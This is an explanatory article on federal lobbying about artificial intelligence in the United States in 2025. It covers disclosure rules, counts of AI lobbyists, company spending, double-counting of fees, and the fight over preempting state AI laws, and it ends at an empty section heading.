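# Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence in the United States in 2025

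## What lobbying filings record, and how many clients reported AI

Companies, trade associations, universities, unions and advocacy groups lobby the U.S. Congress and federal agencies on artificial intelligence (AI). The subjects include safety rules, copyright, research funding, data center construction and exports of advanced chips. Lobbyists had worked on some of these for years under other names, such as autonomous vehicles or facial recognition. The number of lobbyists reporting AI as a subject stayed flat through 2022, began to climb in 2023, after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and reached a record in 2025. The two largest fights that year were over preemption, meaning whether federal law should override state AI laws, and over which AI chips American companies may sell to China.

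Most public evidence on who lobbied, and for how much, comes from reports that lobbyists file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA). Congress passed the act in 1995 to replace a 1946 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*, and amended it substantially in 2007. The act does not limit lobbying spending, but it requires those who lobby to report their lobbying to the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, who publish the reports online.

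### Who has to register, and what they report

The duty to register depends on contacts, time and money. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2021) defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. A lobbying contact is a spoken or written communication about legislation, regulation or policy with a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a senior executive branch official. A former senator who plans a company's campaign but never contacts an official is not legally a lobbyist.

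The money thresholds for registration are low. An organisation with in-house lobbyists has to register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and an outside lobbying firm has to register for any client that pays it more than $3,500. These figures rose from $14,000 and $3,000 on 1 January 2025 (Inside Political Law, *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms*, 2025). Registration is due within 45 days of the start of the lobbying (Gross, *Complying with the Lobbying Disclosure Act*, 2025).

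The registrant files the report, and the client is the organisation it lobbies for. A company that lobbies through its own employees is both. A lobbying firm files a separate report for each client, according to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. A company that retains six firms and also has its own lobbyists can therefore be named as the client in seven reports every quarter.

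The quarterly report, form LD-2, has one line for money and a separate page for each broad issue area. On each page the registrant enters a three-letter issue code, a free-text description of the specific issues, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the names of the lobbyists who worked in that area. The U.S. Code requires the description to include bill numbers and executive actions "to the maximum extent practicable". Registrants name the bodies they contacted but not the officials, so a meeting with the president's chief of staff and a call to a junior aide can both appear as "White House Office".

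Registrants report a good-faith estimate of the money, rounded to the nearest $10,000. For amounts below $5,000, they only tick a box. A lobbying firm reports its income from the client, while an organisation with its own lobbyists reports its expenses, which should include what it paid to outside firms. Suppose a company spends $500,000 on its own lobbyists and pays a firm $100,000 in the same quarter. The company reports $600,000 and the firm reports $100,000, so adding the two reports counts the firm's fee twice.

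The U.S. Code lets organisations that already calculate their lobbying costs for tax purposes use the tax definitions instead of the LDA's. The tax definition for businesses includes lobbying of state legislatures and appeals to the general public, which the LDA's definition excludes. Two companies with identical federal lobbying can therefore report different amounts.

### Two filings from the fourth quarter of 2025

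On 20 January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic signed their lobbying reports for the last three months of 2025 within minutes of each other. Both are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists $890,000 in expenses and four lobbyists. It has pages for three issue codes: CPI (computer industry), CPT (copyright, patent and trademark) and SCI (science and technology). There is no code for AI. OpenAI entered "Artificial intelligence" in the free-text field on all three pages, alongside a few equally general terms: cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright, and privacy. Counting AI lobbying requires searching that field, and the result depends on the words each registrant chose.

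The $890,000 covers all of OpenAI's lobbying that quarter. The report doesn't divide it between AI and copyright, or between Congress and the Commerce and Labor Departments, which OpenAI also contacted. The missing breakdown matters much more for a retailer or cable company that mentions AI once in a long report on taxes, trade and labor law than for OpenAI, whose business is almost all AI. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) puts the federal lobbying of eleven large technology companies at more than $105 million for 2025, a total that includes their spending on every subject.

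Anthropic was more specific. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists two bills by number: the SPEED Act, on federal permits for construction projects, and the GAIN AI Act, on sales of AI chips to China and some other countries. It also lists the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule, a Commerce Department regulation on chip exports, and broader topics, including copyright, education, appropriations, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and AI safety and governance. Anthropic used the same text under two issue codes, so the codes add almost no information.

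Anthropic wrote "all provisions" after each bill it listed. Readers can tell that its five lobbyists worked on the GAIN AI Act but not whether they wanted it to pass, because the LDA does not require registrants to state a position. Readers have to look for a client's position in its public statements, its letters to Congress or news reports.

The absence of bills from OpenAI's filing is harder to interpret. Its lobbyists may have discussed AI policy only in general terms that quarter, or they may have discussed particular bills that the company did not think it practicable to list.

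### The counts for 2025

OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in American politics, counted 774 organisations that reported lobbying on AI in 2025, in more than 3,500 quarterly reports. The number of organisations was 423% higher than in 2020, and the number of reports was 505% higher. OpenSecrets had counted 458 organisations for 2023 and 648 for 2024, according to the news site TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025).

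Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate AI and opposes broad preemption, reported larger numbers in *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026): 1,024 clients and 3,570 individual lobbyists, or 26% of all federal lobbyists. The table gives its results for six years. The text below explains the last two columns, on lobbyist–client pairs and data centers.

| Year | Clients reporting AI | Lobbyists reporting AI | Share of all federal lobbyists | Lobbyist–client pairs | Data-center lobbyists |
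|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 315 | 1,311 | 11% | 1,669 | 61 |
| 2021 | 283 | 1,269 | 10% | 1,617 | 57 |
| 2022 | 304 | 1,332 | 11% | 1,672 | 68 |
| 2023 | 594 | 2,210 | 17% | 3,555 | 74 |
| 2024 | 821 | 3,101 | 24% | 4,792 | 153 |
| 2025 | 1,024 | 3,570 | 26% | 6,110 | 406 |

The Financial Times published a third count on 23 July 2025, which found that more than 500 organisations had lobbied Congress and the Trump administration on AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*. This is compatible with the other two counts because it could cover at most the first half of the year. An annual count also includes clients that first mention AI in their October reports. OpenSecrets' figures for 2024 give an idea of the size of this effect. Its count was up by more than 20% at midyear, according to *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the education company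 DeepLearning.AI, and ended the year 41% above 2023.

Published counts can also mislead when they cover only part of a year. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* gives OpenSecrets' count as 460 in 2023 and 462 in 2024, which suggests almost no growth. The 2024 figure almost certainly covers only part of the year, because the full-year total was 648.

Public Citizen counted 250 more clients than OpenSecrets. Both counts cover all of 2025, so the period does not explain the gap. The treatment of subsidiaries does not obviously explain it either. Tanglis and O'Grady merged some subsidiaries with their parent companies, counting the self-driving car company Waymo as Google and the software company Red Hat as IBM. Merging lowers a count, so it would explain the gap only if OpenSecrets had merged considerably more subsidiaries.

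Search terms explain part of the difference. For its 2024 count, OpenSecrets searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". Tanglis and O'Grady searched for both terms and for data centers, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and large language models. They report that 90% of the lobbyists they counted in 2025 matched on AI or a variant of the term. If the same was true of clients, the additional terms added about 100 of the 1,024 clients, leaving about 150 that the published methods do not explain.

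Public Citizen's wider search found more than twice as many organisations as OpenSecrets' in 2020, but only about a third more in 2025. OpenSecrets' reported rise of 423% to 774 implies that it found about 148 organisations in 2020, when Public Citizen found 315. The gap probably narrowed because filers changed their wording. A carmaker that wrote "autonomous vehicles" in 2020 might now write "AI", and only Public Citizen's search would have caught the older phrase. That change in vocabulary would account for some of the difference in growth between 2020 and 2025, when Public Citizen's client count rose by 225% and OpenSecrets' by 423%.

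Even so, both series jumped in 2023 and have grown more slowly since. Public Citizen's client count rose by 95% in 2023, 38% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. These figures cannot be compared with those in its previous study, from 2024, because that study left out data centers.

### People, pairs and industries

The figure of 6,110 in Public Citizen's report counts lobbyist–client pairs, although the report describes it as the number of lobbyists that clients hired. A lobbyist with five clients that reported AI counts once among the 3,570 lobbyists and five times among the 6,110 pairs. The average AI lobbyist had 1.7 such clients in 2025, up from about 1.3 in 2022, so the number of pairs grew by 265% over those three years while the number of lobbyists grew by 168%.

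Lobbyists counted as working on AI were not necessarily hired for that purpose. A lobbyist who has represented a hospital chain for ten years is counted as an AI lobbyist in the first quarter in which the chain's report mentions AI. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* that if you had done technology lobbying before, you have "probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist". The filings don't show how much of the growth is new work and how much is relabelling.

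The form's layout further inflates the number of people, because registrants list everyone who lobbied in a broad issue area rather than on each item within it. If a trade association names AI and nine other subjects on its computer-industry page and lists twenty lobbyists below, all twenty count as AI lobbyists, including any who spent the quarter on broadband. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that the people in their count work on many issues. The 26% is best understood as the share of federal lobbyists whose reports mentioned AI at least once during the year. It does not measure how much of their time they spent on AI.

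A smaller problem is that, without unique identifiers, a lobbyist who appears as Matt in one report and Matthew in another can be counted as two people. In July 2025, the offices that run the disclosure system were still working on a redesign meant to give each lobbyist an identifier, according to the Clerk of the House's *Assignment of Unique Identifiers for Reports Filed by Registered Lobbyists* (2025).

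Businesses and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 lobbyist–client pairs, or 82%. Unions, universities, advocacy organisations and other non-corporate clients accounted for the remaining 1,094. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, had the most AI lobbyists of any client, with 91, followed by Microsoft (63), Meta (55), the tax-software company Intuit (51), and Amazon and Adobe (48 each). All of the top 30 clients and 91 of the top 100 were companies or corporate trade groups. The 82% is a share of pairs, and the corporate share of spending could be higher or lower.

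Nearly every industry now mentions AI, and one lobbyist told Bloomberg Government that there is no such thing as an AI client. Software and services companies had 1,448 pairs from 200 clients. Media and entertainment, a category that includes Google and Meta as well as Netflix and News Corp, had 434 pairs from 54 clients. Financial services had 382 pairs from 58 clients, including 42 pairs for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Tanglis and O'Grady also found 57 defense clients, spread across several categories, with 259 pairs. The chipmaker Nvidia had 28 AI lobbyists, as many as Walmart and the American Hospital Association and fewer than the medical-device maker Medtronic.

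Public Citizen attributes 30% of all AI lobbyists to the software industry in both its report and its press release, *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. But the industry's 1,448 pairs are only 24% of the 6,110 total. They are 29% of the 5,016 corporate pairs, and the report's figures for media (9%) and finance (8%) are also correct only as shares of the corporate total.

The other percentage concerns lobbyists who mentioned data centers. The PDF of the report says their number grew by 497%, from 68 in 2022 to 406 in 2025, which is calculated correctly. In the web version, Tanglis and O'Grady also start from 68 but give the growth as "nearly 500 percent" in the summary and 449% in the body. The 449% matches growth from 74, the figure for 2023, so it looks like a two-year rate in a sentence about three years. Sludge gives a different figure for 2023, 78. These discrepancies make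 little difference to the overall trend. The number rose about sixfold from 2022, and most of the increase came in 2025.

### What keyword searches miss

Keyword searches miss filings that describe AI lobbying in other words. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that some clients who reported lobbying on "energy infrastructure" were probably lobbying on data centers, but their count leaves these clients out because the phrase covers so much else. Bloomberg Government found an Nvidia filing that mentions only trade in semiconductors, although most AI companies run on Nvidia's chips. These omissions make the counts too low, while relabelling and the long lists of names on each page make them too high. Nobody has measured either effect closely enough to say which is larger.

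Some attempts to influence AI policy never produce a filing. Tanglis and O'Grady note that lobbying data do not include data-center companies' work at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale electricity markets, or in the consultations that grid operators hold with their members. The consulting firm of Richard Glick, a former chairman of the commission, represents the Data Center Coalition in the consultations of PJM Interconnection, which runs the wholesale market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. The coalition is a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic.

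## What AI companies, trade groups and advocates spent

Outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. They earned $37.2 million of that in the fourth quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. In December, Bloomberg Government had used the same method to estimate almost $92 million for the first three quarters, which fits the full-year figure.

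Because quarterly reports do not divide fees by subject, the reporters searched them for more than thirty keywords and added up the income on every report that matched. If a client paid a firm $60,000 for a quarter's work on tariffs, patents and AI, the whole $60,000 went into the total. This raises the total, as do keywords such as "big data", "robotics", "internet of things" and "smart glasses", which catch some work that has little to do with AI.

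Leaving out in-house filings avoids counting outside fees twice, but it lowers the figure by excluding everything that companies such as Meta and Microsoft spent on their own lobbyists. The keywords also miss some relevant work, because the list includes "GPU", a type of chip used for AI, but not "semiconductor". The $130 million is probably more than outside firms earned for AI work, but it may be less than the total spent on AI lobbying.

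Outside lobbying firms earned $2.84 billion from all subjects in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Lobbying Firms* (2026). Fees from reports that matched an AI keyword made up less than 5% of that, although Public Citizen found that 26% of federal lobbyists had reported lobbying on AI. The two figures are compatible because Public Citizen counts a lobbyist with ten clients even if only one of them mentions AI, while Bloomberg Government's AI total includes only that client's fee.

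Relabelling inflates growth in both fees and the number of clients, because a long-standing client's whole fee counts toward the AI total once its report mentions AI.

### Company totals

Totals for individual companies come mainly from the companies' own reports and cover every issue they lobbied on, not just AI. The largest technology companies also lobbied on issues such as privacy, digital taxes, content moderation and children's online safety.

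The table draws on *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, and on *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a DeepLearning.AI article that repeats totals from Bloomberg. Most of the 2024 figures marked "about" are calculated from published growth rates. Where publishers disagree, the table gives both numbers.

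| Company | 2024 ($ million) | 2025 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 24.3 | 26.29 |
| Amazon | slightly more than in 2025 | 17.89 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 12.3 or about 14.8 | 13.10 or 16.62 |
| Microsoft | about 10.3 | 9.36 or 10.1 |
| Nvidia | 0.64 | 4.95 or 4.97 |
| Anthropic | about 0.7 | about 3.1 |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | 2.99 |
| AMD | less than in 2025 | at least 2.6 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | less than in 2025 | at least 1.3 |

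The last two rows are minimums. AMD, which competes with Nvidia in AI chips, spent $1.1 million in the second quarter and $1.5 million in the third, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*. Andreessen Horowitz spent $1.3 million in the third quarter, its first quarter above $1 million. Its lobbyists worked on digital assets, tax and financial technology as well as AI.

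Spending grew fastest among companies that had barely lobbied before. Nvidia's total rose almost eightfold, and 2025 accounted for about 80% of its federal lobbying spending since December 2022. Anthropic's total more than quadrupled. Among the established companies, Meta and Alphabet spent more than in 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and the software company Oracle spent slightly less, and the chipmakers Qualcomm and Intel made large cuts.

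Alphabet, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Snap and X spent a combined $71 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Issue One. This is well below Sludge's figure of more than $105 million for eleven companies, largely because Issue One left out Amazon, whose $17.89 million would have raised its total to about $89 million. Issue One also left out Apple and Anthropic, but included $8.3 million from ByteDance, which spent the year fighting over the forced sale of its video app TikTok. The $71 million is a reasonable measure of these companies' overall lobbying but a poor measure of their lobbying on AI.

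### OpenAI and Anthropic by quarter

The frontier labs OpenAI and Anthropic have narrower interests than Meta or Amazon, so their totals are a better guide to AI lobbying. Most of the 2025 figures come from Axios' quarterly coverage, including *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). OpenAI's second-quarter figure is its annual total minus the other three quarters. Anthropic's third-quarter figure comes from Legis1, a company that sells lobbying data, and its first-quarter figure is an estimate based on the 344% increase that Axios reported a year later.

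| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $560,000 | about $360,000 |
| Q2 2025 | about $620,000 | $920,000 |
| Q3 2025 | $920,000 | $1.01 million |
| Q4 2025 | $890,000 | $840,000 |
| Q1 2026 | $1.0 million | about $1.56 million |
| Q2 2026 | $1.2 million | $1.97 million |

Anthropic spent slightly more than OpenAI in 2025, although OpenAI spent more in the first and last quarters. Together they spent about $6.1 million over the year, less than the $6.5 million Meta spent in the fourth quarter alone.

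Anthropic and OpenAI both spent more in 2026. Anthropic spent over $3.5 million in the first half, more than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and OpenAI spent about $2.2 million. Quartz (2026) reported that their combined second-quarter spending was roughly double that of a year earlier.

### What gets counted twice

Some published totals are higher than those in the companies' own reports because they count fees paid to outside firms twice. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), which does not have the force of law, confirms that in-house totals must include everything paid to outside firms.

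Nvidia first reported $1.44 million in lobbying expenses for the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the financial data company Quiver Quantitative. A report in the U.S. Senate's lobbying database shows that Nvidia paid one outside firm $120,000 for the same quarter. If Nvidia followed the guidance to include payments to outside firms in its own total, adding the two reports would count the $120,000 twice.

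Trade association dues create another overlap. Under the guidance, companies should ask each association how much of their dues goes to lobbying and include that share in their own totals. If $100,000 of a chipmaker's dues goes to lobbying and the association spends it on an outside firm, the same $100,000 appears in the chipmaker's expenses, the association's expenses and the firm's income. A total that combines companies with their trade associations can therefore count this money twice, even if it excludes lobbying firms.

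In *Income vs Expenses*, a thread on OpenSecrets' data forum, Bach (2025) asked how to avoid these problems. Dan Auble, a senior researcher at OpenSecrets, recommended leaving out the firms' reports when the client files its own. He added that no method can produce an accurate dollar amount for a single issue.

The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's lobbying spending at $1.18 million for the third quarter of 2025 and $1.1 million for the fourth, about $170,000 and $260,000 above Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic was paying several outside firms at the time, and the article probably counted those payments twice. It also calls the quarterly amounts monthly.

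The 2025 ranking by Legis1 shows the same pattern on a larger scale. It puts Meta's spending at $30.0 million, $3.7 million more than both Bloomberg and Issue One report, and says Meta used 22 outside firms. Legis1 warns that spending can be counted in more than one way when an organisation files its own reports and also hires firms.

### Why Alphabet has two totals

Bloomberg put Alphabet's 2025 lobbying spending at $13.10 million, and Issue One put it at $16.62 million. The lower number fits the in-house reports. Axios reported that Google spent $3.6 million in the third quarter and $3.4 million in the fourth, which leaves $6.1 million for the first half of the year under Bloomberg's total and $9.6 million under Issue One's. The higher amount would mean that spending then fell sharply, which Axios did not report.

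An amended report probably doesn't explain the gap, because there was also a gap in 2024. Tech Transparency Project's *Google ‘Shell Game’ Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View* reports that Google disclosed $12.3 million that year, while Issue One's growth rate implies about $14.8 million.

Outside fees are large enough to explain the difference. Legis1, which appears to include them, lists $17.0 million for Google. But Issue One's total for Meta matches Meta's in-house reports, so outside fees explain the difference only if Issue One counted them for Google but not for Meta.

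That could have happened because Google's in-house lobbyists file under the name of a subsidiary, Google Client Services LLC. In its analysis of outside fees, Bloomberg Government had to combine that subsidiary with two other clients, Google LLC and Google Cloud. A researcher who removed outside fees only when the client's name matched the in-house filer's would remove them for Meta but could leave some in for Google. Separate filings for other Alphabet companies, such as Waymo, could also add to the total. The combination of subsidiaries and outside fees is the most plausible explanation, and it might also account for the smaller gap in Microsoft's totals, but neither publisher has confirmed the cause.

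The subsidiary creates another problem with both of Alphabet's totals. Under the official guidance, a company that files in-house reports must include the cost of the time its executives spend lobbying, even if they are not legally lobbyists. Current and former Google employees told the Tech Transparency Project that Google stopped counting that time after it moved its lobbyists into the subsidiary in early 2020, because the executives did not work there. Google's reported spending fell from $2.74 million in the last quarter of 2019 to $1.8 million in the first quarter of 2020.

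Google called the move a technical change and said it complies fully with the law. William Luneburg, a law professor who co-edited a manual on lobbying law, argued that the act does not allow it. The Tech Transparency Project calculated that one week of lobbying by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have cost at least $4.3 million in 2022, when his pay was almost $226 million. That $4.3 million is more than the difference between Alphabet's two totals for 2025.

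### Why Nvidia has two totals

Nvidia's two totals are much closer. Issue One gives $4.95 million, and the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on the executive branch, gives $4.97 million. Quiver Quantitative first listed Nvidia's fourth-quarter spending as $1.44 million and later as $1.46 million. An amended report would explain this $20,000 difference, which is also the gap between the two annual totals.

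Even with an amendment, $50,000 of each published total remains unexplained. Nvidia spent $3.46 million in the first three quarters, according to ICCR, a coalition of investors that presses companies on social issues. Adding either version of the fourth quarter gives $4.90 million or $4.92 million, each $50,000 below the corresponding published total. Adding all outside fees would have produced a larger gap, since a single firm reported $120,000 in one quarter. The $50,000 could come from a change to an earlier report or from one firm's fee, but it does not materially affect the finding that Nvidia's spending rose almost eightfold.

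### Trade groups and copyright owners

The US Chamber of Commerce spent $71.2 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other organisation in Legis1's ranking. That is about as much as the eight technology companies covered by Issue One spent combined, though Legis1's figure may count some outside fees twice. The Chamber lobbied in 33 issue areas. Public Citizen counted 91 lobbyists working on AI for the Chamber, almost as many as its 95 in-house lobbyists.

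Trade groups that focus on technology spend much less on lobbying. Neither the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, nor the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, is on Legis1's list of the fifty largest spenders, so by its count each spent less than the $10.8 million spent by the fiftieth. TechNet and NetChoice, two other technology trade groups, spent $440,000 and $60,000 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Many technology companies also belong to general business groups such as the Chamber, so the technology groups' spending is only part of the industry's lobbying through associations.

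Copyright owners lobbied against AI companies on some bills and policies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record labels, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. Bloomberg Government found that the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Apple, Anthropic or AMD did.

These comparisons cover only fees paid to outside firms. The music groups rank high because they relied heavily on such firms, but they did not necessarily outspend Apple. Apple spent $2.7 million on lobbying in the fourth quarter alone, much of it evidently on its own staff. Andreessen Horowitz paid outside firms $1 million in 2025, over 220% more than in 2024, but its total lobbying spending was higher than that in the third quarter alone.

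The RIAA wanted to protect its members' copyrights from AI companies that train models on the members' music. It also lobbied on the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would make companies and individuals liable for unauthorized digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness. RIAA chief executive Mitch Glazier told Bloomberg Government that the Trump administration's position had moved in the group's favor between May and December, but he did not say how much of the change he attributed to lobbying.

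### AI safety groups

The Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that lobbied for measures against catastrophic risks from AI, spent $77,591 in the first quarter of 2025, according to Legis1's summary of its filings. OpenAI spent about seven times as much that quarter. Meta spent an average of about $72,000 a day over the year.

The center used only its own lobbyists and had spent $483,720 since December 2023. That figure may be unreliable, because Legis1 also credits one of the center's lobbyists with reports worth $531,720, more than the organisation's total.

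Two other groups that want stronger safeguards, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation, do not appear in the rankings by Legis1 or Issue One. Those rankings cover only large spenders or selected technology companies, so they don't give a total for AI safety lobbying. Such a total would also leave out some organisations that lobbied for safety rules. Anthropic listed AI safety and governance in its reports and spent $3.1 million, more than six times what the Center for AI Policy had spent since 2023.

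### Spending outside the filings

Companies can also pay for advice that never appears in an LDA report. TurbineOne, a defense company that uses AI, hired the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners to advise it on how to present its message about AI. The firm is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so it does not disclose the fee, Bloomberg Government reported. Under the LDA's definitions, a company that runs advertisements asking voters to contact Congress must report the cost of planning the campaign if it supports lobbying, but not the cost of the advertising space.

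Political donations were larger than lobbying spending. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Their donation was more than eight times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The Brockmans were also among the largest funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports the AI industry. Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials who favor AI, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

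LDA registrants and their lobbyists report certain political contributions twice a year on a separate form. But the Brockmans gave the $25 million personally, and an executive who is not a registered lobbyist does not have to file that form. Super PACs disclose their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Comparing companies' political spending therefore requires combining several sets of records and deciding whether to attribute an executive's donations to the company.

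Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft also pledged money for President Trump's White House ballroom. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* suggested that such donations and the pro-AI super PACs may have achieved more than conventional lobbying, because the White House made most of the important decisions on AI policy. Lobbying reports cannot show whether this is true, but they do show that lobbying of the White House and the rest of the president's executive office rose by more than 70% across all subjects in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government.

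## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI, but by mid-2025 the states had enacted dozens of AI laws, on subjects such as deepfakes, algorithmic discrimination and the unauthorized use of artists' work. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law under the U.S. Constitution, so one act of Congress could have suspended most of these state laws. Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to pass such a measure, first in a tax-and-spending bill and then in the annual defense bill. After both attempts failed, President Trump turned to an executive order.

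### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt at preemption took up a few pages of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained much of Trump's domestic agenda. Section 43201 of the version passed by the U.S. House of Representatives would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". States could still have kept such laws on the books and passed new ones.

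The bill defined an "automated decision system" as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. That covered much more than chatbots, and could include a lender's credit score or an insurer's pricing formula.

The bill had two exceptions. States could still enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. They could also enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy, provided those laws put no special burdens or unreasonable fees on it. Read literally, the second exception did not protect an ordinary consumer protection law, because such a law does not aim to help AI companies. The law would have survived only if a court decided that it did not "regulate" AI.

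The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May 2025. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill's drafters had added the phrase about interstate commerce and the exception for criminal penalties shortly before the vote.

### The case for a single standard

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz treated the ban as a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). But companies left much of the lobbying to trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, which represents internet and telecommunications companies. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, urged Republicans on X to keep the ban, and Marc Andreessen shared posts supporting it.

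The table shows what the main companies and trade groups wanted. Most of the trade groups' positions come from statements that Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's chief Senate sponsor, collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee's AI Provision*. Google's and OpenAI's positions come from Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (August 2025).

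| Organisation | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Wanted the ten-year ban |
| Microsoft | Warned against 50 conflicting state approaches to AI safety and security |
| Google, OpenAI | Pressed the White House and Congress to block state AI rules |
| Anthropic | Opposed the moratorium |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Supported a ten-year moratorium on state and local rules |
| Consumer Technology Association | Asked Congress to keep the ten-year moratorium in the final bill |
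| National Retail Federation | Supported a temporary moratorium on existing and future state AI laws |
| National Association of Manufacturers | Supported efforts to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork" |
| Information Technology Industry Council | Supported the Senate's $500 million AI program and a national framework |
| American Innovators Network (startups) | Supported a temporary pause |

They mainly argued that companies cannot easily comply with fifty different sets of rules. The Chamber said that conflicting rules would hurt small businesses most, and the American Innovators Network said that startups could not afford to follow them all. The Consumer Technology Association argued that a moratorium would give Congress time to write national rules. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said he favored "a moderate and innovation-friendly regulatory regime at the federal level".

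Opponents replied that the bill contained no such regime. Cochrane objected in a Fox News opinion piece, *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, that the bill would suspend state protections for a decade without adding federal ones. This is a strong objection to the House text, which imposed no duties on AI developers and would not have ended the moratorium early if Congress failed to act. The moratorium might even have made federal rules less likely, because companies that face many different state laws have a reason to accept a federal one, and the moratorium would have removed much of that reason for ten years.

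Lobbying reports reveal little about these positions because registrants do not have to state them. When a company leaves the lobbying to the Chamber, it appears in the Chamber's report, which covers every subject from taxes to trade.

### The Senate rewrite

Senate Republicans could not simply adopt the House text because they were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need to end debate. The Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions from reconciliation bills if they have only an incidental effect on the budget, and a plain ban on enforcing state AI laws was unlikely to meet that test.

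Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Roll Call (2025) reported on 6 June that the committee's first version offered $500 million for AI infrastructure to states that paused their AI rules. The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in underserved areas.

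The two sides then disagreed about whether the condition applied to $500 million or to the whole $42.45 billion program. *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, quotes the revised text of 25 June, which applied the ten-year pause to any state "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated" after the bill became law. "This section" was the part of the U.S. Code that governs all of BEAD. The Commerce Department had already obligated the original money, or formally committed it to the states, but had paid out very little. The bill would have let the department withdraw those commitments from states that broke the pause.

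Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, used Utah as an example. The state had a $317 million commitment and a law requiring businesses to tell consumers when they are interacting with generative AI. Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that Utah would have had to certify that it was not enforcing its AI laws before it could spend the $317 million, even if it wanted none of the new money.

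Cruz rejected this reading. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, his office called the $500 million program optional and said it would not affect "tech-neutral" state laws, such as those on consumer protection. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, wrote that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which an optional program could do only if every state joined it.

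The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, had approved the revised provision but then reportedly advised Cruz to rewrite it. A new draft on 27 June resolved nearly all the problems the Center for American Progress had identified, although the group still saw a risk in one phrase. By the time senators voted, the provision was far weaker than the House's ban because, according to Insurance Journal (2025), the pause applied only to states that wanted part of the $500 million.

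### The failed compromise and the vote

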